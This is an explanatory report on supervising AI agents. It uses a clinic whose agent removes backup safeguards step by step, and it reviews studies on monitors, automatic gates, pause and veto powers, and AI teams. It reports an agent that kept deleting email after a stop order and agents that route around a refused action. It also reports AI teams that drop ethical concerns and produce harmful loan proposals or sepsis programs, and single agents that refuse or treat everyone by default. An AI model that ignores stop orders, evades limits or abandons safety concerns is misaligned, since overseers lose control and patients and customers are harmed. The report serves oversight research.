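| Prompt with exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
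| Full log in time order, with the user's restriction | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Nearly three quarters of the improvement came simply from giving people the facts. The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so the difference between them shows how much it helped that the ledger assembled those facts for the reviewer. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the ledger did 7.9 percentage points better, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The ledger may therefore be no better than a good log at preventing unsafe approvals, although people decided faster with it.

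The ledger did not help when the harm depended on several linked steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a chain that passes through several files, and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step explanation. The clinic's owner would need neither, because a number can summarize her chain.

Half the requests in the study were forbidden, far more than any real owner would see. If only one request in a hundred were forbidden and the same rates held, people using the ledger would refuse about 18 legitimate requests for every forbidden one they caught. They would probably also become less attentive. Even under the study's conditions, the best screen let through almost a quarter of the forbidden requests, so an owner should not be the only safeguard against a serious loss caused by the agent.

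### Blocking the step automatically

In a separate test without volunteers, Hossain and colleagues added an automatic gate that blocked any action the monitor classed as a violation or unknown. They ran two agents, based on small language models, through tasks with and without an attack. One agent carried out forbidden actions in 52 of 120 attack runs without the gate and in 6 with it. For the other, the number fell from 58 to 7.

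The gate also stopped some legitimate work. The first agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks instead of 104, and the second 106 instead of 110. When the monitor received only part of the record, it recognized 51 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69, and the first agent finished only 76.7% of its harmless tasks because the gate blocked whatever the monitor could not assess. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a person with a note of what is missing. This is a sensible use of an owner's time because she can often get information that the software cannot, for instance by asking a technician whether a backup disk still works.

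Two further tests show that the monitor depends on both a memory of earlier steps and the user's own stated restriction, for which generic warnings about "sensitive actions" are a poor substitute. Without the memory, it recognized only 16 of the 80 cumulative violations. With the memory but without the restriction, it recognized 30 and raised three times as many false alarms.

Enforcing the threshold at the clinic takes no judgment, so a gate could do it. The owner's judgment matters for what the count leaves out, such as whether the three remaining safeguards all depend on the same building.

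### Supervising without watching every step

An owner could instead try to follow everything the agent does, but few people do this even on their own projects. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey of software practitioners, only 30.8% of respondents reviewed an agent's changes step by step. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that the dominant pattern in agent products is to look only at the finished result. At the clinic, an owner who did that would have found a storage system with no safeguards left.

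Better summaries help less than one might expect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that browses the web, each with 12 participants. In the last study, participants judged whether the agent's answers were correct. Each participant tried both an ordinary record of the agent's steps and a redesigned version that listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, contradicted or unknown, and spelled out the agent's assumptions. People who caught an error took about 230 seconds with the redesigned version, compared with 271 with the ordinary record. But accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, too small a change to mean much with 12 participants.

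More worryingly, people's average confidence in wrong answers they accepted as correct rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The green check marks may have contributed, because they followed the agent's own reasoning and appeared even when it wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement. In an earlier study in the series, people often defended a wrong answer by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The clinic's agent also followed a reasonable process, asking before every removal.

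Hossain and colleagues found that confidence matched accuracy slightly better with their ledger than with the log. This may be because the ledger's facts came from an independent recorder, but they did not test that explanation. They also say that researchers still need to test whether people notice when the ledger's summary is wrong. Until that is tested, an owner should treat a neat summary as a reason to check the evidence behind it.

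Another AI model could pick out the decisions that deserve the owner's attention. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight models on this, partly with real coding sessions in which a user had later objected to something the agent did, such as a cleanup step that risked deleting data the user wanted to keep. Grouping the evidence by activity improved most of the models' results, but on the real sessions none scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any measure. Such a monitor could flag problems that no rule covers, but it would miss too many to replace the rules.

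The remaining option is for the owner to decide in advance when the agent must stop and ask. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that reviewing individual actions defeats the purpose of using an agent, while reviewing overall patterns reveals some harms only after they have happened. They propose that the person in charge set rules and "escalation conditions" before the agent starts and revise them after each run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends human decisions at defined points, based on how risky and reversible an action is.

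The Singapore document would also relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is reasonable when the concern is that the agent will make mistakes, but a good record on individual steps doesn't justify relaxing a limit on their total. Relaxing approvals would not have helped the clinic, whose agent did exactly what it had described all five times.

### Facts the agent cannot supply

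The owner also needs to know that the records are accurate. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, an agent logged that it had put three items in an online shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two items.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes software that compares the lasting changes an agent has made with the changes somebody approved, and lets later work continue only if they match. In controlled tests on business tasks, the software rejected every mismatch in 39 combinations of task and fault, and let every correct run through. It cannot catch a harmful change that somebody approved. It would show the clinic's owner that the agent had removed the second safeguard and nothing else, which she must know for her count to be right.

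A safeguard can also stop working without anyone removing it. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes a real failure much like the clinic's. An engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, deleted data from the main database by mistake. The company had several ways to recover it, but its daily backups had been failing because of a mismatch between software versions, and its mail server had rejected the warnings. Staff had never switched on disk snapshots for the database because they assumed the other methods were enough. An engineer had already wiped the second copy of the database while trying to repair it.

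GitLab restored the database from a copy that an engineer had happened to make for testing about six hours earlier. Without it, the newest usable copy would have been almost a day old. The company said it had not tested its backups because nobody owned the procedure. One of its remedies was to assign an owner for data durability, and the backup policy it now publishes covers monitoring and test restores. Several of GitLab's backup methods did not work, so an owner who had counted them on a diagram would have been falsely reassured. The clinic's owner should count a safeguard only if somebody has recently restored records from it.

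### The power to pause

Companies describe how people can watch agents far more often than how people can stop them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what the agent did, 6 clearly showed the points at which someone could intervene, and 2 clearly showed ways to recover from a mistake. Companies may have controls they do not publish, but an owner should not assume that they do.

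The owner's most urgent power is to pause the plan. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting on her email, but it began deleting messages in bulk. She used her phone to order it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer that hosted it (Krebs on Security, 2026). Yue explained that the agent had lost her instruction when it condensed its record of the conversation, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026).

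Yue could see everything and had every right to stop it, but she had no control that worked without the agent's cooperation. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recommends relying on such controls, because withdrawing an agent's password or closing its account works whatever the model writes in reply. The clinic's owner does not really have this power if she can pause the plan only by sending the agent a message or finding an engineer. She can test this before the plan begins by ordering a pause during a harmless task. If the agent changes anything after the order, her control is incomplete.

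The pause must also leave the system in a safe condition. Perez gives the example of a freight train that its engineer parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013. Firefighters dealing with a small fire shut down the locomotive that supplied the air brakes, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. An agent that stops halfway through moving backups from one disk to another might leave neither disk with a complete copy, so the clinic's agent should finish or undo the current move before it pauses.

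### The power to refuse

An owner who can only object is an adviser, because the agent can still act on a manager's approval after she refuses. A removal dated after her refusal is a sign that this has happened. Perez describes how California dealt with a similar gap after a 2012 refinery fire. Any refinery employee may now recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. The five managers could be given the right to recommend stopping the agent, but the owner needs the right to order it.

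Her refusal also has to cover the effect, not just the particular step. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that needs approval to email anyone outside the company. The agent instead adds an outsider to a meeting, and the calendar sends the message. Similarly, if the owner refused to let the clinic's agent delete the old backups, it could shorten the time the storage system keeps them, and the system would soon delete them. She should therefore refuse any change that would leave fewer than three working safeguards, however the agent makes it.

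### The power to demand a fresh decision

Refusing one step leaves all the earlier approvals in force, including those based on a mistaken belief. The owner must be able to cancel any approvals the agent has not yet used and send the whole plan back to the people who approved its parts. Otherwise, those people keep discussing the next step, as Boeing's engineers did while their safety analysis still described an earlier version of MCAS. To check for this problem, the clinic can look for a document, dated after the second removal, in which somebody approved the whole plan as it then stood. If every approval on file concerns a single safeguard, nobody has approved the whole plan.

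A fresh decision also needs conditions for restarting. The FAA set no return date when it grounded the 737 MAX, and Perez notes that it lifted the order only after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. The clinic's managers might similarly agree that the plan can continue once staff have added and tested a new safeguard.

People who have the power to stop something often don't use it. Pilots must abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but Perez cites a finding that they do so only about 3% of the time. Perez also studied 1,213 recorded incidents in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, and found that nobody stopped the system in 972 of them. In 340 of these, someone could have stopped it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the authority or the technology for it was missing, usually the authority. These numbers are rough,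 since two AI models classified the incidents and initially agreed on this question in only about 60% of them. Still, they suggest that the agent should stop by itself at a point fixed in advance and continue only if the clinic's owner says so, rather than run until she calls a halt.

### The power to order reversal

The owner can put a safeguard back only if the clinic prepared for this before it was removed. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring something exactly. There must be a complete record of its earlier state, the person restoring it must already have the authority to do so without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed version. Without that record, the clinic can only compensate for the loss. For example, a backup made today restores the number of copies, but not last year's versions of the records.

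Reversing an agent's edit can do damage too. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file to its state before the edit also erased what someone else had added since. The owner should therefore ask what else has changed before she orders a reversal.

Many systems don't offer this power. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 publications. At the clinic, the owner could ask where the first safeguard is now and how long it would take to restore. If nobody can answer, she has to treat every removal as permanent, and refusing the third is her last chance to intervene.

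### An ownership statement for the clinic

The letter appointing the head of patient records can include these terms:

Under the ownership statement for the clinic's storage savings plan, the head of patient records owns the outcome until the clinic closes the plan in writing. She must make sure that the clinic can restore every patient record after a fault, which requires at least three working safeguards. A safeguard is working only if staff have restored sample records from it in the past 30 days. With each request that affects a safeguard, the storage system, not the agent, shows her how many safeguards are working now and how many would remain, what the agent has already changed, which other requests are waiting, and whether and how quickly staff could put the safeguard back. The agent changes no safeguard until she agrees, whoever else has approved. Her agreement covers one change and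 lapses if the number of working safeguards changes first. The agent switches a safeguard off, and deletes it only after she has seen a successful test of those that remain. When only three working safeguards remain, the agent stops, and it restarts only after she and the managers concerned have reviewed the whole plan. Nobody may approve a change that would leave fewer than three. She may pause the plan or order staff to put a safeguard back at any time. Ownership passes to her deputy, the senior records officer, only when the deputy signs a note listing the current count, all waiting requests and all refusals. If neither can be reached, the agent waits.

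The operations manager can still appeal if the owner refuses either of the first two removals. The handover note matters because it passes on the count. Without the count, a deputy who took over after the second removal would see the third request just as the third manager did.

Before the plan starts, the clinic's technicians have to make the statement true. The storage system must reject any safeguard change the owner hasn't agreed to, and the agent must not hold a password that bypasses this check. Otherwise the statement is only another instruction that the agent might lose.

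Suppose the agent now sends the same five requests. After the first manager approves, the owner sees that four working safeguards would remain and agrees. After the second manager approves, she sees that three would remain and agrees again. The agent switches off the second safeguard and stops.

The third manager might still approve the next request, since it looks as harmless as the earlier ones, but the agent has stopped and cannot act on that approval. If the automatic stop failed, the owner would see that the removal would leave two working safeguards, and would refuse it. If she carelessly agreed, the storage system would reject the change, because nobody may reduce the number of safeguards below three. If she were on vacation, her deputy would have the count in the handover note.

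If one of the five safeguards had already failed, as GitLab's daily backups had, the count would start at four and the agent would stop after removing one. In either case, the clinic restores its records after the fault from the three working safeguards. It saves the cost of one or two safeguards instead of five, and the operations manager has to look elsewhere for the rest of the savings.

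## Whether naming one owner changes behaviour

In the clinic example, the records survive partly because the head of patient records does what her letter of appointment asks, but real people sometimes ignore such letters. Researchers do not seem to have tested directly whether a person who owns an AI agent's plan prevents more harm than a group of equal approvers would. The closest evidence comes from teams of AI agents, which researchers can run hundreds of times with and without a named owner, and from experiments on people who share a decision or expect to answer for one.

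### AI teams that do worse than one agent

In April 2026, Shen, Zhu and colleagues compared single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same model in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. In all twelve tasks, profit or savings conflicted with other people's interests. Ten tasks involved writing business proposals in situations based on conduct that US federal agencies had penalized, and two involved writing software. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, teams on average scored higher on the business goals and lower on ethics than single agents.

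One task was to make a bank's consumer loans more profitable. A single agent refused to target poor and minority borrowers and proposed financial education instead. A team of agents proposed finding customers in low-income zip codes, selling them loans that encouraged refinancing, and preparing documents to defend these practices to regulators.

AI models graded the proposals and might have rewarded cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues had people rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams' proposals averaged 0.38 and the single agents' averaged 0.72. Single agents also refused more often, and refusals got high ethics scores. Without the refusals, the gap on the AI graders' seven-point scale is still 2.27 points, down from 2.92.

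One run of a software task went wrong in much the same way as the clinic's plan. The agents had to build a program that recommends popular news articles while limiting misinformation. One agent wrote documentation that listed reducing misinformation as a goal. Another wrote ranking code that put the articles most likely to be misinformation first. Neither saw the other's work. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's recommendations, compared with 20% of a single agent's.

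Shen and colleagues think dividing up the work causes much of the problem, because an agent with a narrow task tends to drop any concern its instructions don't mention. Agents that did raise ethical concerns had little effect. In the consulting teams, teammates ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them.

The gap depends on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared on the consulting tasks and one software task, but stayed the same size on the news task. Two OpenAI models showed no general gap, but this is not very reassuring, because one scored low on ethics even when working alone, and teams of the other often failed to send emails in the right format.

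### Testing the explanation

Social psychologists use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for the tendency of members of a group to do less about a problem than each would do alone. In a follow-up study, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether this explains the gap. (The two studies share several authors.)

In the main task, the agents had to write a program that reads hospital records and decides whether to discharge each patient or treat them for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case of sepsis is fatal. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

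Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, and no program could treat 27 of them and stay within budget. Treating those 27 and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The budget covers treatment for only 14 people, so staying within it would leave at least half of the sepsis patients to die. The agents knew both goals, so their programs show which one they gave more weight.

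In each team, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message one another. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most arrangements about 30 times with each of five Claude models. They also set a news task like the one in the earlier study. The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored on safety than a single agent. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught or, in the news task, the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

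| Model | Gap on the sepsis task | Gap on the news task |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A company that tried it only on the news task would have concluded that it was safe to use in teams.

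Srinivasan and colleagues had an AI model read the agents' transcripts to find out what the teams were doing differently. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three happened less often in ordinary teams than when one agent worked alone, and the evidence from the other models was similar. Agents that noticed a problem sometimes said that someone else should fix it, argued that it did not need fixing, or said nothing.

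Across the five models, the teams' sepsis scores were about 24 points below the single agents'. Adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the gap to 4 points, so these behaviors account for 84% of it. Most of that reduction came from adjusting for whether an agent tried to fix the problem. Scores were especially low in runs where an agent noticed the harm but nobody tried to fix it.

This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, but it isn't proof. Srinivasan and colleagues controlled whether agents worked alone or in teams, but not which agents ran tests or fixed problems. An agent that happened to be more cautious might have done more testing and also written a program that treated more patients.

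### Which remedies worked

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several obvious remedies, but none reliably closed the gap. They told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program and should fix any problem, even in another coder's part. In other teams, agents had to review one another's work, sometimes with instructions to look for safety problems. In another version, coders had to report any safety concern to the manager, who would decide what to do.

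Naming one of the eight coding agents as safety lead worked better. The manager chose the lead, who could change any file and had to make sure that the finished program met the safety goal. In a separate version, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole program before dividing up the work, and every coder received it. Combining the safety lead with the specification worked best.

The comparison between one responsible coder and eight is the most useful for the clinic. When all eight were responsible, each was free to fix the others' work and had instructions to test the whole program. Each had much the same duty and power as the safety lead, but shared them with seven others. The instructions differed in other ways too, so the number of responsible agents may not explain the whole difference.

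The manager could read the files but not edit them, and it depended on coders to notice and report problems. A human owner who can only pass on advice and waits for complaints has the same weaknesses.

The next table shows how far each arrangement raised the safety score above an ordinary team's, in percentage points averaged over the five models:

| Arrangement | Gain on the sepsis task | Share of that gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing | Gain on the news task |
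|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 74% | 4.3 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 |
| Lead and specification | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |

On the sepsis task, the lead and the specification seem to work in different ways. Teams with a lead tested their programs and fixed problems more often. Teams with only a specification did not, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the specification made each coder more cautious about its own part. That difference is a good reason to use both. But the averages include large differences between models. A lead raised the score by 79 points with Mythos Preview and made almost no difference with Opus 4.1, which had little gap to close.

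The news task suggests that naming a lead does little by itself. A lead without a specification raised the score by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance, and the score fell with Opus 4.1. Combining a lead with a specification was again the most reliable remedy, but with Opus 4.6 the team still scored 8 points below a single agent.

One possible reason is that the harm was harder to see in the news task. In ordinary teams, at least one agent noticed harm in about 27% of sepsis runs but only 7% of news runs. There was also less room for improvement, because only 45 of the 90 test articles were genuine and any full list of 50 had to include at least five false ones. Testing, noticing and fixing explained 16% of the gap between teams and single agents on this task, and that share was not statistically clear. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a strong explanation for the failures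 on the sepsis task but a weak one for those on the news task.

Srinivasan and colleagues also repeated the ten consulting tasks with an ethics lead who had authority over the team but stood outside its chain of command. With Opus 4.1, teams with this lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent, and adding a specification raised the score further. Most of the other models had smaller gaps to begin with. Some comparisons rest on few runs because many agents produced no proposal to grade, and in the worst case the study excluded 124 of 150 runs.

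All the agents in this study were Claude models, and each team used only one model. The goals also could not all be met. The clinic's goals conflict less, since it can remove two safeguards and still restore its records, so an owner there has an easier choice than the safety lead did.

### People who share a decision

People also behave differently when the result doesn't seem to depend on them. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered participants, most of them students, €10 if they agreed to the killing of a healthy mouse. The mice were left over from laboratory breeding and would otherwise all have died, but participants learned this only afterward. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money.

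Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Each person could take €10, but if anyone in the group did, all eight mice would die. This time 58.6% took the money, and every group's mice died. People who thought their own choice was unlikely to matter were more willing to take the money. Falk and colleagues estimate from the participants' choices and beliefs that only about 9% would have agreed to kill eight mice if deciding alone.

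The difference between 46.0% and 58.6% is barely statistically significant, but a second experiment found a larger one. In it, 481 people chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups of eight, where one selfish choice canceled the whole group's donation. When the groups unexpectedly had to choose again, the share rose to about 71%, while repetition made almost no difference to people deciding alone. Approvers may likewise refuse less often once they learn that their refusals never stop anything.

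In some groups, members decided one at a time, knowing what earlier members had chosen, and 72.1% kept the money. Once somebody had canceled the donation, only 8 of the 153 people who chose later turned the money down. A fifth manager who knew that four safeguards were already gone would be in a similar position, although she could raise the alarm and the participants could not.

Falk and colleagues advise organizations to attribute responsibility to individuals, which goes slightly beyond what they tested. People who decided alone had both responsibility for the result and full control over it. If the experimenters had merely named one of the eight as responsible, any of the other seven could still have had the mice killed. For the clinic, the experiments are better evidence for giving the owner a binding veto than for giving her a title.

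Another difference is that the participants gained money by doing harm, while the clinic's managers gained little or nothing from approving. But both groups thought that one more refusal would change nothing.

### Answering for results or for decisions

An owner also expects to explain herself. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock defined accountability as the expectation that others will evaluate one's decisions and ask for reasons. This expectation can make people more self-critical. But people who have already committed themselves and then suffer a setback may try to justify what they did, which Lerner and Tetlock call defensive bolstering. It is therefore better to tell an owner about her duty before she approves anything.

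The effect of naming an owner may also depend on what she has to justify. Others can judge her by how things turned out (outcome accountability) or by how she made the decision (process accountability). In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared the two among people who had invested in a project and then received bad news about it. *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, by Pala, Vriens and Vennix, reports that people who expected an evaluation of their decision process put less money into the failing project, while those who expected an evaluation of their original investment tended to put in more.

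This result may not be true. Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues repeated the experiment as closely as they could and did not find the effects (*Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, 2021). They also found none when they tried again with more people and a stronger form of accountability.

Other experiments give process accountability some support. In *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*, Moser, Wolff and Soucek analyzed the decisions of 76 students who played managers mentoring an unsuccessful trainee. Over eight rounds, the students read mostly negative reports and decided whether to keep him. Some expected to explain their decision process to a committee of experts, which made them more willing to give up on him, but mainly in the later rounds, because they first gathered information. An agent could remove all five safeguards while its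 owner was still gathering information, which is a good reason to set the stopping point in advance.

In a study of near misses by Tetlock and a coauthor, people who had to answer for their decision process invested less in projects that had nearly failed, and more in projects that had nearly succeeded, than people who answered only for results. This habit is useful in an owner because a clinic with three safeguards left has no margin, even though it has lost nothing yet.

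However, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, reject the view that process accountability is always better than outcome accountability, although it did improve some judgments in their three studies. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* also points out that nearly all the earlier experiments lasted a single session and used problems with known answers. Someone who answers for results over many months has time to learn from them, which a single-session experiment cannot measure.

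The experiments do not settle which kind of accountability makes owners more careful. Fairness is the better reason to judge an owner by whether she took reasonable steps, as managers are judged under Britain's Senior Managers Regime. A fault can destroy records even after she makes a sensible decision.

### Side effects of having an owner

An owner might defend a failing plan because admitting failure would make her look bad. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. A 1976 experiment by Staw suggested that people put more into a failing project when they feel personally responsible for choosing it. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for his results.

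Information may help people invest a little less in a failing strategy. Pala and colleagues asked students to play company directors who had backed a discount strategy for a supermarket chain. After bad news about the strategy, students who received no help invested an average of about €624,000 out of a possible €1 million. Those who received a list of important factors to watch invested about €489,000, and those who received a diagram of how the factors affected one another invested about €433,000. Of the differences between the three groups, only the one between the diagram and no help was statistically clear.

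Pala and colleagues also describe experiments by William Boulding and others on managers with failing new products. Better information did not help these managers, because they distorted it to justify what they had already done. The remedies that worked best were setting a stopping rule in advance and having a different person decide whether to continue.

The clinic's arrangement uses both. The agent stops when three working safeguards remain, whatever the owner thinks of the plan by then, and the owner is not the operations manager who wanted the savings. But once she has agreed to two removals, she has decisions of her own to defend. If either turns out badly, the head of the clinic should ask someone who doesn't work closely with her to decide whether the plan restarts, since a loyal colleague might defend her decisions too.

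The opposite danger is that an owner refuses too much, and Srinivasan and colleagues' results give some reason to worry about this. With Mythos Preview, teams that had both a lead and a specification scored about 25 points higher on the sepsis task than a single agent with ordinary instructions. But a high safety score can reflect indiscriminate caution as well as good judgment, because a program can catch every case by treating everybody, at $4,000 per patient. In Shen and colleagues' version of the task, single agents running on Opus 4.5 mostly wrote programs that treated all patients by default. Similarly, the approval screen that worked best in Hossain and colleagues' study also led human volunteers to turn down more legitimate requests.

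The letter of appointment already limits this by accepting two removals and allowing an appeal. The clinic should also have the owner give a reason for every refusal and review her refusals as carefully as her agreements. If she refuses the first removal when four working safeguards would remain, the number remaining cannot be her reason. She may have a better one, such as that two of the four are in the same building, but if she has none, she is probably protecting herself.

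Approvers may check less because they know that an owner will look at the request after them. Shen and colleagues' study of AI teams provides some evidence, as reviewing agents tended to run existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own. In one run, an agent that had designed a balanced way of ranking news articles approved another agent's plan that maximized misinformation. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may also make the agent that does the work less self-critical.

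Srinivasan and colleagues' published results do not show whether a safety lead has this effect on its teammates. The results cover only whether *any* agent tested the program, so they would look the same if the lead did all the testing and the seven other coders did less than before. The transcript reader scored each agent separately, so the researchers could find out from the data they already have.

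At the clinic, each manager should remain responsible for a question that the owner can't answer for her, such as whether her own department still uses the safeguard. She should answer before the owner decides, so that she can't simply agree with the owner. The clinic can also occasionally send managers a practice request that any careful manager would refuse. If managers refuse fewer of these after the owner is appointed, they are leaving the checking to the owner.

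### From AI teams to human owners

A safety lead in an AI team acts on its instructions, with no career to protect and no prospect of discipline if the program fails. The sepsis results therefore show that a clear assignment, combined with the power to act, can change what a team does without any threat of punishment. They don't establish whether adding such a threat would have any further effect. It might make a human owner more careful, or it might make her defensive and turn her into a moral crumple zone.

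Assigning one owner is the part most likely to carry over to people. Someone has to test the whole, and a person who knows this is her job has less reason to assume somebody else is doing it. The written specification should carry over too, since a human owner also needs to know what she is protecting. But a safety lead in these experiments worked on one program from start to finish. A human owner may have other duties, and her attention may fade after fifty requests, as it did for the testers at Anthropic.

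Experience with named owners in organizations does not show whether naming one owner changes behaviour, because the reports on the Senior Managers Regime do not compare the decisions of named managers with those of managers who share responsibility.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by giving groups of five people the same storage plan on a practice system, with an agent that asks to remove one safeguard at a time. In some groups, all five would be equally responsible for the records. In others, one member would be named the owner but have no special powers, and in the rest the owner could also stop the plan. Everyone would see the same running count of safeguards. The researchers would record how often each group lost its records, how many harmless removals it refused, and how carefully the other four members checked their own requests. Comparing the first two arrangements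 would show the effect of the title alone, and comparing the last two would show the added effect of the power to stop the plan.
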